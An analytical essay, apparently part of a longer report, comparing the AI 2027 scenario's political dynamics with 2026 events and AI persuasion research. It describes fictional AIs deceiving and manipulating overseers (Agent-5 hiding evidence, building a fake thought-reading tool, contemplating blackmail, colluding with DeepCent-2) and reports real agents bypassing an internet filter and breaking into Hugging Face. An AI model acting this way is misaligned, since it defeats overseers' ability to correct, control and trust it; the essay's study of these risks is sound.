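In *AI 2027*, voters know about Agent-4 by October 2027, and many want it stopped. The President is one of the few elected officials who can stop it, but he believes that slowing OpenBrain down would mean losing to China. For eight months, he has learned about the company's models largely from the company itself.

### How OpenBrain keeps the President on its side

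In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute in February 2027. It does so because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now", and officials might find out anyway and be displeased if OpenBrain kept quiet. OpenBrain also wants favors from the White House, which can cut red tape, help protect the models from theft, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors.

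A memo gives the President options ranging from leaving OpenBrain alone to nationalizing it. He defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who argue that nationalization would ruin a valuable company, and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract. By the spring, after China steals Agent-2, military and intelligence staff have joined OpenBrain's security team, and the President has ordered cyberattacks on DeepCent, which the company and the government now both treat as an enemy.

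By August the President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, wonders whether the AIs might be doing the same. When he asks how alignment works, OpenBrain tells him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. He has few other people to ask, because only 5 of the 50 officials with full knowledge of Agent-2 came from the AI Safety Institute, the one body on the list whose main job is testing AI.

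The job training and unemployment insurance that voters get that month make sense from the President's point of view. Most of the anger is about jobs, and money can soften that anger without slowing OpenBrain.

Events in 2026 give some support to the claim that only the executive can stop a developer. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. When Anthropic wanted to expand that group from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn 2026) describes the result as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. No statute required it. But the White House was limiting outside access to Mythos, and Anthropic could keep using the model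 itself.

### The race argument

Officials and executives in *AI 2027* give the race argument in fragments. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. If OpenBrain slows down, DeepCent will take the lead.
2. China won't slow down too, or the US couldn't trust it to.
3. Whoever leads when superintelligence arrives will hold decisive power, and it is far better for the US to hold it than for China.
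4. OpenBrain's AI will do what Americans tell it to do.

The characters conclude that OpenBrain shouldn't slow down. They argue openly about the lead, China and power, but usually leave out the claim that the AI will obey, even though the lead is useless to them if it doesn't.

DeepCent is two months behind in September 2027, so OpenBrain would still be in front after a pause of a few weeks. The slowdown ending suggests that a pause that short can be enough to learn the most important fact, since researchers there catch Agent-4 lying in about a month. China has 10 percent of the world's computing power, while American companies have 70 percent. In August, China's AIs speed up research 10 times, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain, so the gap would probably grow if left alone. The worry about losing the lead still has some basis, because DeepCent gains ground so quickly after the slowdown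 that the President steps in to protect OpenBrain's position.

**China's willingness to stop.** Chinese diplomats raise arms control in August without success. By then American officials have sketched a treaty, noting that large datacenters are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a model for inspections, but they prefer to widen their lead. When China's leader offers concessions in November, the President could reasonably suspect a trick, since China is behind, has an obvious interest in a pause, and has already stolen a model. But he could have sent negotiators while OpenBrain kept working. Talks would have risked little, and they were the only way to find out whether the offer was real.

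OpenBrain's leaders object to a pause because the US is winning, and they don't claim that China would cheat. In September the company couldn't pause because DeepCent was only two months behind and might catch up. In November it won't pause because DeepCent is three months behind and OpenBrain doesn't want to waste its lead. If both a small lead and a larger one are reasons to continue, no lead would justify a pause.

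The claim that a superintelligence would give its owner decisive power rests on reasoning about what one could do, because nobody has ever had one. In *AI 2027*, defense officials worry that a six-month lead in hacking could leave an opponent blind and defenseless. Real officials have not consistently acted as if they shared this worry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records show that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. The White House in *AI 2027* instead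 tightens export controls. In 2026, the race with China seems to have influenced Washington more when it was deciding whether to regulate an American company than when it was deciding whether to let one sell chips to China.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official values American control of superintelligence at 100, Chinese control at 20, and an AI that obeys nobody at 0. She thinks OpenBrain's AI has a 50 percent chance of disobeying if the company races on and a 20 percent chance if it pauses first. China's AI, built in a hurry, also has a 50 percent chance of disobeying. Racing is then worth 50 to her. Pausing is worth 80 if the US keeps its lead and 10 if it doesn't, so she should favor a pause unless she thinks the chance of losing the lead is above about 43 percent. If she instead thinks each country's AI has only a 10 percent chance of disobeying, and that a pause would cut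 the chance for OpenBrain's to 4 percent, she should accept no more than about an 8 percent chance of losing the lead.

Two officials who fear China equally can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about Agent-4. The debate before the committee's October vote is mostly about whether Agent-4 is misaligned. The worried researchers say it may be, and their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive.

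Public anger has little bearing on this argument. Being furious about losing a job to AI doesn't contradict any of the four claims, and the President can agree that voters are angry and still think the country has to race. Only the majority that wants to negotiate with China in November challenges the argument directly, by rejecting the claim that China won't stop.

### A testing order, postponed and then signed

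The closest real parallel to the President and his advisers came in May 2026. The Trump administration had begun the year hostile to AI safety rules. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office, and his officials dismissed talk of danger as fearmongering. The administration's position changed because of the AI model Mythos. The National Security Agency began using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and the administration started planning a review of new models before their release. Platformer attributes the reversal to Mythos and also mentions that the backlash against datacenters was setting the administration at odds with its own voters. Officials' own fear therefore probably contributed more to the plan than public pressure did.

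Under the planned order, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. Trump postponed the signing on May 21, when executives were already on their way to the ceremony. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that.

Kahn attributes the change of mind to a last-minute campaign by David Sacks, an investor who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks called the President, and so did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

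This closely resembles the February scene in *AI 2027*, in which the President takes the industry's advice over a staffer's options. The real industry, however, was divided. Two of the leading developers supported the order, while their competitors were among the men who called the President. The decision also went against public opinion. More than 60 of Trump's own supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter that week asking him to test powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety and so had an interest in the result, 79 percent of Republican voters favored such tests.

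Trump signed a version of the order on June 2, without a ceremony. The review period was now 30 days instead of 90, and the text ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models, which it said would chill free speech and innovation, as WTOP's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026) reports. The lobbying had delayed the order by twelve days and coincided with the shorter review period, but it didn't stop the order, perhaps because officials were still frightened of Mythos.

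The order would do little to constrain a company like OpenBrain, because the 30 days count back from a public release and OpenBrain has no plans to release Agent-2 or Agent-4.

A second voluntary arrangement followed on September 29, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump said the firms would "self-police," according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signing came days after OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models and five weeks before an election, so public concern may well have influenced its timing. But no court can enforce the accord, and it gives no official a vote to stop a model, a power that government members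 of the Oversight Committee have in *AI 2027*.

### The money and the midterms

Companies also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants light federal regulation. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections and Public First spent more than $63 million.

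Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone probably doesn't explain the result. The victory drew intense objections from OpenAI's employees, after which Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to the campaign against regulation. OpenBrain's employees, by contrast, use their influence to protect their chief executive.

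The networks then mostly stayed out of the contested general elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. According to Sledge's figures, as reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

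On November 3 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The table lists contested races in which AI money or datacenters played a part. Most of the spending figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | How AI figured in it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Pro-industry groups spent over $4 million for Darline Graham; her opponent's ads called her "Data Center Darline" | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
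| Ohio Senate | Sherrod Brown campaigned against datacenters; the $64 million spent to defeat him came from the crypto industry | Sherrod Brown (Democrat) |
| Maine Senate | A conservative AI group spent $810,000 for Susan Collins | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
| Michigan Senate | The same group spent about $1 million for Mike Rogers | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Pete Ricketts (Republican) |
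| Colorado, 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel (Democrat), an author of the state's AI law |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout in her primary; a pro-regulation group opposed her | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
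| New Jersey, 2nd district | A contested datacenter in the district | Zack Mullock (Democrat) |

The results in this table are weak evidence of how voters feel about AI, because Democrats won nearly everywhere. They even took a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. Public First also lost in Alabama, although it supports the stricter rules that most voters want. Success rates are weak evidence too. Leading the Future got 41 of its 48 candidates elected and Public First 10 of 17, but Leading the Future had put much of its money behind candidates in safe seats. White's headline comparison, $74.7 million on the losing side of contested races against $28.3 million on the winning side, includes the crypto money in Ohio.

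Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 were boosters. This is weak evidence that being a booster hurt them, because Republicans in Congress tend towards the booster end on datacenters and the article doesn't compare the losers with the Republicans who kept their seats.

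Datacenters were a major factor for over half of voters in exit polls, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans opposed a new datacenter in their area but still voted Republican. The issue therefore probably moved few loyal partisans, though a few can be enough to decide a close race.

Jeff Van Drew, a Republican, won New Jersey's 2nd district by 17 points in 2024. A large AI datacenter was later going up in Vineland, and one of its developers had called his support critical. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* reports that hundreds of residents came to council meetings, some put up signs reading "Republicans for Mullock", his opponent, and Van Drew lost by three points.

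The argument for racing China on AI doesn't seem to have helped Republicans. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that "beat China" did not resonate where it needed to. But a President can act on the argument even if voters don't believe it, as the President in the *AI 2027* scenario does.

### What the new Congress can do

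The election weakens part of the footnote that dismisses Congress, because the opposition party will run the committees that can issue subpoenas from January 2027. Senator Ed Markey has joked that technology executives will face a great deal of paperwork. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and brief Congress on them. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, to require audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. In the scenario, OpenBrain does this in secret from January 2027. A law requiring disclosure would inform the public as well as Congress.

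At least one new House member would go further. William Lawrence of Michigan campaigned against local datacenters and called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No presidential candidate in *AI 2027* goes that far.

Passing a law is much harder. The Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election that AI regulation can't pass without those 60 votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, the Democrats would need at least 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives to override him. The network can therefore lose elections and still block a law by keeping a few dozen legislators on its side. The footnote is too pessimistic about what Congress can find out, but it is probably right that Congress can't stop a developer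 against the President's wishes unless many members of his own party turn against him.

### States and cities

States have passed AI laws without the President's approval. The computer industry's trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These included California's law on frontier models, discussed earlier. New York's legislature passed Bores's bill the same year, and the governor signed a softer version in December. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the trade association had asked him to veto it.

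*AI 2027* assumes that a friendly White House could protect OpenBrain from laws like these. So far the White House has tried and mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's attempts had become a statute by the end of November 2026.

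Lawsuits helped AI developers weaken Colorado's 2024 AI law before any judge had ruled. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the law, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops many of the original's testing requirements.

It is hard to say how much public anger contributed to the state legislation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states had stepped in because Congress hadn't acted. Legislators have a reason to act when they know most voters want rules, but individual sponsors matter too. Bores and Rutinel were both pushing AI bills before the issue became prominent in elections. Earlier in 2026, Fiefia withdrew his own bill, which would have required companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He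 plans to reintroduce it.

Public pressure is a much clearer cause in the fights over datacenters. In November, voters in 43 cities chose to restrict them, according to NDTV Profit. Unlike polls, these votes are binding, and they limit something developers need. But a local victory can be slow to take effect. New Jersey's environmental regulator fined the operator of the Vineland datacenter $1.1 million for running dozens of gas generators without permits and told it to apply for permits or stop by November 6. The developers are contesting the fine and have reportedly kept the generators running.

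### When a company pauses itself

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the strongest evidence that a leading developer can bear the consequences of slowing down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

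On September 20, an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said within days that it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in tests.

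The shelved release is the least impressive of these steps, because OpenBrain in *AI 2027* also withholds Agent-2 while using it to speed up its research. The September pause, by contrast, applied to OpenAI's own use of its models, and the safety team in *AI 2027* asks for the same kind of pause on Agent-4.

No law required any of this. The company made the decisions itself, and the immediate cause was what its models had done. Public pressure probably made doing nothing riskier, since a company whose agents attack outsiders can lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. OpenBrain faces much weaker evidence, because Agent-4 hasn't attacked anyone. Alarming test results may be easier to explain away than a break-in at another company.

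The first pause also delayed OpenAI by only weeks. It shows that a developer will sometimes accept a short delay while its competitors keep working, but not whether one would give up a lead it expected to determine who controls the future.

### The nuclear freeze

Americans have tried to stop an arms race before. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, called on the US and the Soviet Union to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons together. Because both countries would stop, the proposal answered the objection that the US would be disarming alone. On June 12, 1982, perhaps a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That year voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, and about seven in ten Americans supported it in polls.

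President Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze, arguing that it would lock in Soviet advantages. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, and later that month it voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In November, after huge protests in Europe, new American missiles arrived in West Germany. A year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze. According to polls, millions of the people who voted for Reagan had wanted the arms race to stop.

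The movement didn't get a freeze, and historians disagree about how much else it changed. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that protest in the US and abroad pushed Reagan towards arms control. He cites Reagan's 1983 remark to his secretary of state that, if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf credits the movement with helping to bring the administration to talks on long-range weapons in 1982.

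Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) gives more weight to Reagan himself, who had long hated nuclear weapons. If Lettow is right, the protesters were pressing a president who already partly agreed with them. David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) is more critical of what happened to the movement, which it says lost strength as politicians took up its language and turned its demand into milder proposals.

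In December 1987, five and a half years after the march to Central Park, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles, including the ones that had arrived in West Germany in 1983. The treaty seems to have required public pressure, a frightened leader and a willing rival. In *AI 2027*, Americans have a willing rival by November 2027 and a President who had doubts in August, but they have less than two months left.

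## How AI systems come to manage public opinion

Even if the public finds out in time, cares enough and has a President willing to listen, its disapproval can constrain AI developers only if its opinions are its own. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Americans gradually lose that independence between November 2027 and 2030. Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 secretly designs to protect Agent-4's interests, wins over officials first and the public later, mostly by being useful and with hardly any propaganda.

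### Officials come first

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 inside the company in November 2027. With access to the company's messages and e-mail, Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people. It knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop the work, and it makes sure the committee never sees any. Evidence that would earn it more freedom reaches the committee quickly and in polished form. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which works in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

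In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get access to Agent-5, and almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. It slants its advice a little and trades favors. For example, it suggests to one official that a certain senator might support his plans in return for help with hers. It mostly follows the rules, and it would blackmail a stubborn official only if it were extremely sure that nobody would find out. A few people refuse to use Agent-5, but rivals who use it outperform them, so it doesn't have to change their minds.

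In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, only very well. In an appendix on superpersuasion, the project explains that it deliberately doesn't claim a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. It thinks the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already believe the AI is trustworthy and have other things to worry about, such as the opposition party, jobs and China.

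This makes the story easier to believe, but it understates how unusual Agent-5's position is. A human lobbyist who talked for hours a day with most of the cabinet, the leading legislators and the generals, and remembered all of it, would have enormous influence without any special charm. The scenario therefore depends less on Agent-5's persuasiveness than on nearly all senior officials being willing to rely on the same adviser.

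### How the public stops objecting

Americans in the story are furious in October 2027 and cheerful by the holidays, when the economy is booming, politics is friendlier and every phone has wonderful new apps. Only powerful people can talk to Agent-5 at that point, so its charm in conversation can't explain the change. The products it designs and the politicians it advises presumably can, but two months is very little time for a country to get over a leaked memo about an AI that may be out of control.

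A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power. The public dismisses them because earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, massive disinformation and stock market crashes did not come true. Agent-5 discredits its critics by behaving well over time, without having to argue with them. By mid-2028, people who worry about AI safety are mocked, and some of them admit they were wrong.

There is a precedent for this. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected a flood of deceptive AI fakes. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that about half of the known cases weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that the rest would have been cheap to make without AI. But the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 have since helped the critics, and this part of the scenario would now require the public to forget such incidents more easily.

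**Generous treatment of people who lose their jobs.** OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to everyone in 2028. Many people lose their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 working in government manage the change so well that the people affected are happy about it. Tax revenue is growing as fast as the economy, and the politicians Agent-5 advises are unusually generous. Agent-5 does not have to persuade anyone, because people's lives really improve. Most of the earlier anger was about jobs, so this probably removes more opposition than anything else Agent-5 does.

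Compensating people for lost jobs may not work as well as the scenario assumes, because money replaces only part of what a job gives them. In *Unhappiness and Unemployment* (1994), Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald found that unemployment was associated with lower well-being among Britons than any other characteristic they looked at, including divorce. Clark's later *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) supports the scenario more, finding that unemployment hurts less when many people nearby are unemployed too. Neither study covers a country where nearly everyone loses their job and gets richer.

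The slowdown ending describes the same happy transition in nearly the same words, but there the AI in charge is Safer-4, which is loyal to its American developers. So people's contentment with how an AI treats them doesn't show whether it is misaligned.

In the race ending, even suspicious people often mellow after long conversations with Agent-5, which is "so darn lovable and wise". That one sentence is the only place in the ending where an AI changes ordinary people's minds by talking to them, and it is the part researchers can test most directly.

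**Captured institutions.** In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs are replaced by Consensus-1, a model that secretly serves both of its misaligned predecessors. People know that the AIs could overpower them, but they grow more trusting with every week that passes without a betrayal. Those still unhappy can enjoy astonishing new entertainment or post angry messages that change nothing. In early 2030 Consensus-1 seeks permission to build on land where people live. People would once have resisted, but trillions of dollars are at stake, and the "total capture of government and media" makes permission easy to get. A few months later Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone.

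The AI Futures Project hardly explains how AIs capture the media. The main hint is that people in the media start using software and small AIs designed by Agent-5 in December 2027, but a newspaper can use an AI's software and still criticize it. This gap matters less because humans have probably lost control by the end of that month. After that, managing opinion mainly keeps people calm while the AIs build robots and factories.

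### Who spreads the propaganda

Before the committee's vote, the only propaganda bots in *AI 2027* are Chinese and Russian, and they try to turn Americans against AI. In August 2027, defense officials wonder whether an AI could run propaganda campaigns better than intelligence agencies can. The race ending never shows Agent-5 flooding social media with fake posts, but in the project's follow-up story, AIs run tens of thousands of fake accounts.

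In the slowdown ending, tests in February 2028 find that Safer-3, given a government's resources, could easily outdo the best human organizations, such as the CIA, at mass influence campaigns. Safer-3's campaigns would also be cheaper, faster and harder to trace. The public version of Safer-4, with its secret instructions to improve AI's image, comes out three months later. By 2029 a still more advanced successor is so good at public relations that it "smooths over a lot of possible dissent". People can ask the AI on their phone nearly anything and get an honest answer, except on certain topics.

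So the AI with the clearest instructions to manage public opinion appears in the ending in which humans stay in control. An appendix on power grabs describes how a president or company executive who controlled superintelligent AIs could end up running a "superficial democracy", in which the AIs either fake the elections or manage public opinion so well that they don't need to fake them. The Oversight Committee could do the same.

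If an AI managed public opinion, polls would also be useless as a warning, because politicians who followed them would be responding to the AI's influence while believing they were responding to voters.

### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults rated how much they agreed with a political statement on a 100-point scale. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to move them towards a particular position, and everyone rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

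On average, the AI conditions moved people's opinions 9.4 points further than a control with no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was about 3 points (41 percent) more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Combining the most persuasive models and methods produced an estimated shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

The AI was most persuasive when it packed its messages with facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. A method for picking the most persuasive of several replies made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as GPT-4o. But about 30 percent of the claims from the most persuasive combinations were wrong, compared with 16 percent on average.

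Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with people skilled at persuasion. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best.

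| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
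| AI limited to human length and speed | – | – | About 10 |
| AI | – | – | About 13 |

The researchers measured the shifts against a friendly chat about a non-political topic. No individual human did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance. The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It sent nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

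In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins over suspicious users by being lovable as well as wise. In the experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. An AI that explains things well probably has an advantage, but the evidence that its charm would change people's politics is much weaker.

The fourth experiment tested behavior by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. But when the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

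The effects on opinion also faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the newer experiments, the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

An AI can have a more lasting effect on some beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was no higher two months later. In the scenario, people who suspect a conspiracy also calm down after talking to an AI, but their suspicions are correct.

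### From a paid chat to an angry country

A 13-point shift in an experiment doesn't mean that an AI company could raise its approval by 13 points. The participants had agreed to take part, were paid, and spent a median of 14 minutes reading one side's arguments, whereas an angry citizen outside the experiment can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this problem in both papers, and in the 2025 paper they call it perhaps the most important limit on what AI persuasion can do in practice.

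If one in ten American adults agreed to such a conversation about AI and moved as far as the British participants did, average opinion among all American adults would at first shift 1.3 points towards the company's position. Some months later, less than 0.2 points of that shift would remain. The company would probably reach fewer of its critics than its admirers, so the real effect could be smaller.

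The difficulty is getting people to listen, not persuading those who do. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans. But disagreeing with a policy is different from distrusting the speaker. The participants had no reason to think their partner worked for a company they disliked, while everyone in *AI 2027* knows who made Agent-5. Knowing this might matter less than expected, since researchers haven't found that labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. To find out, they would need to test an AI that openly defends its own unpopular maker.

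People in an ordinary political fight also hear from the other side. After a 14-minute conversation with OpenBrain's AI, a worker might talk to her union, read about layoffs or lose her own job. The experiments first measured opinions before any of that could happen, and most of the effect had faded by the follow-up.

People talk to Agent-5 constantly, an advantage that no experiment has reproduced. Suppose that one conversation moves someone 10 points, that 40 percent of the effect is left a month later, and that the effects of repeated conversations add up. After many monthly conversations, that person would be about 17 points from their original view right after each one and about 7 points from it just before the next. Nobody knows whether effects do add up like this. Later conversations might have less effect because the person has already heard the best arguments or is tired of the subject.

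The people who most dislike an AI company might avoid its products, but that becomes hard once Agent-5 is in government, workplaces and phones. Outside the scenario, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, mostly for reasons unrelated to politics. An AI that helps someone with her taxes every month has many chances to mention that regulation would make the AI worse, even if she never agreed to discuss politics.

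### Influence operations so far

Real influence operations look more like the Chinese and Russian bots in *AI 2027* than like Agent-5. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when the accounts should like, share or reply to other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

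OpenAI described several more operations in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* in June 2025. One, probably from China, used ChatGPT to write posts and the replies to them, to make the posts look popular. Most of the operations reached few real people. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with a report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

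These operations mostly automated what troll farms already did, and they had the same trouble finding an audience. That may be changing. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert operations are now reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, the format that worked best in the experiments.

The published cases probably understate the risk, because AI companies mainly catch people who misuse the companies' own models. Someone who ran a downloaded model on a private computer wouldn't appear in these reports, and the 2025 experiments showed that a small model can be persuasive. But humans chose the goals and targets in all of these cases, so none involved an AI influencing the public for its own ends, as Agent-5 does.

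### Whether people would have AI on their side

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that people facing a hostile superintelligence would have defensive AI tools of their own. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has long argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves. According to a commenter on LessWrong's *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he goes through the AI's possible weapons (biotechnology, hacking and persuasion) and argues that each is "far from a slam dunk".

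The experiments suggest two possible defenses against AI persuasion. Participants were very bad at noticing when their partner made false claims, but the researchers' automated fact-checker gave ratings that agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, so a phone could plausibly check an AI's claims while its owner reads them. Another tool could shorten and slow down the AI's messages, since this was enough to remove its advantage over expert debaters.

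Fact-checking would be a weak defense against Agent-5. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so an AI could steer people's opinions by choosing which true claims to mention. Agent-5 does roughly this when it plays down arguments that go against its interests. A useful tool would have to detect what the AI had left out, which is much harder. A tool that shortened messages would make Agent-5 less useful as well as less persuasive, so many people would probably turn the tool off.

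The best reply to Buterin comes from the commenter on LessWrong, who points out that AIs would make the defensive tools in *AI 2027*, and that the best AIs are working together. Those AIs could choose not to invent a tool that threatened their plans, or make a bad version of it. Buterin's argument would therefore need many more independent AIs than the scenario has.

The story supports this reply. Agent-5's fake mind-reading tool is the kind of sabotaged defense the commenter has in mind. OpenBrain also uses older models to watch Agent-5, but two of them are obsolete and Agent-4 sides with its successor. In early 2028, DeepCent-2, an independent Chinese model, works out what Agent-5 is doing, but it has misaligned goals of its own and makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone.

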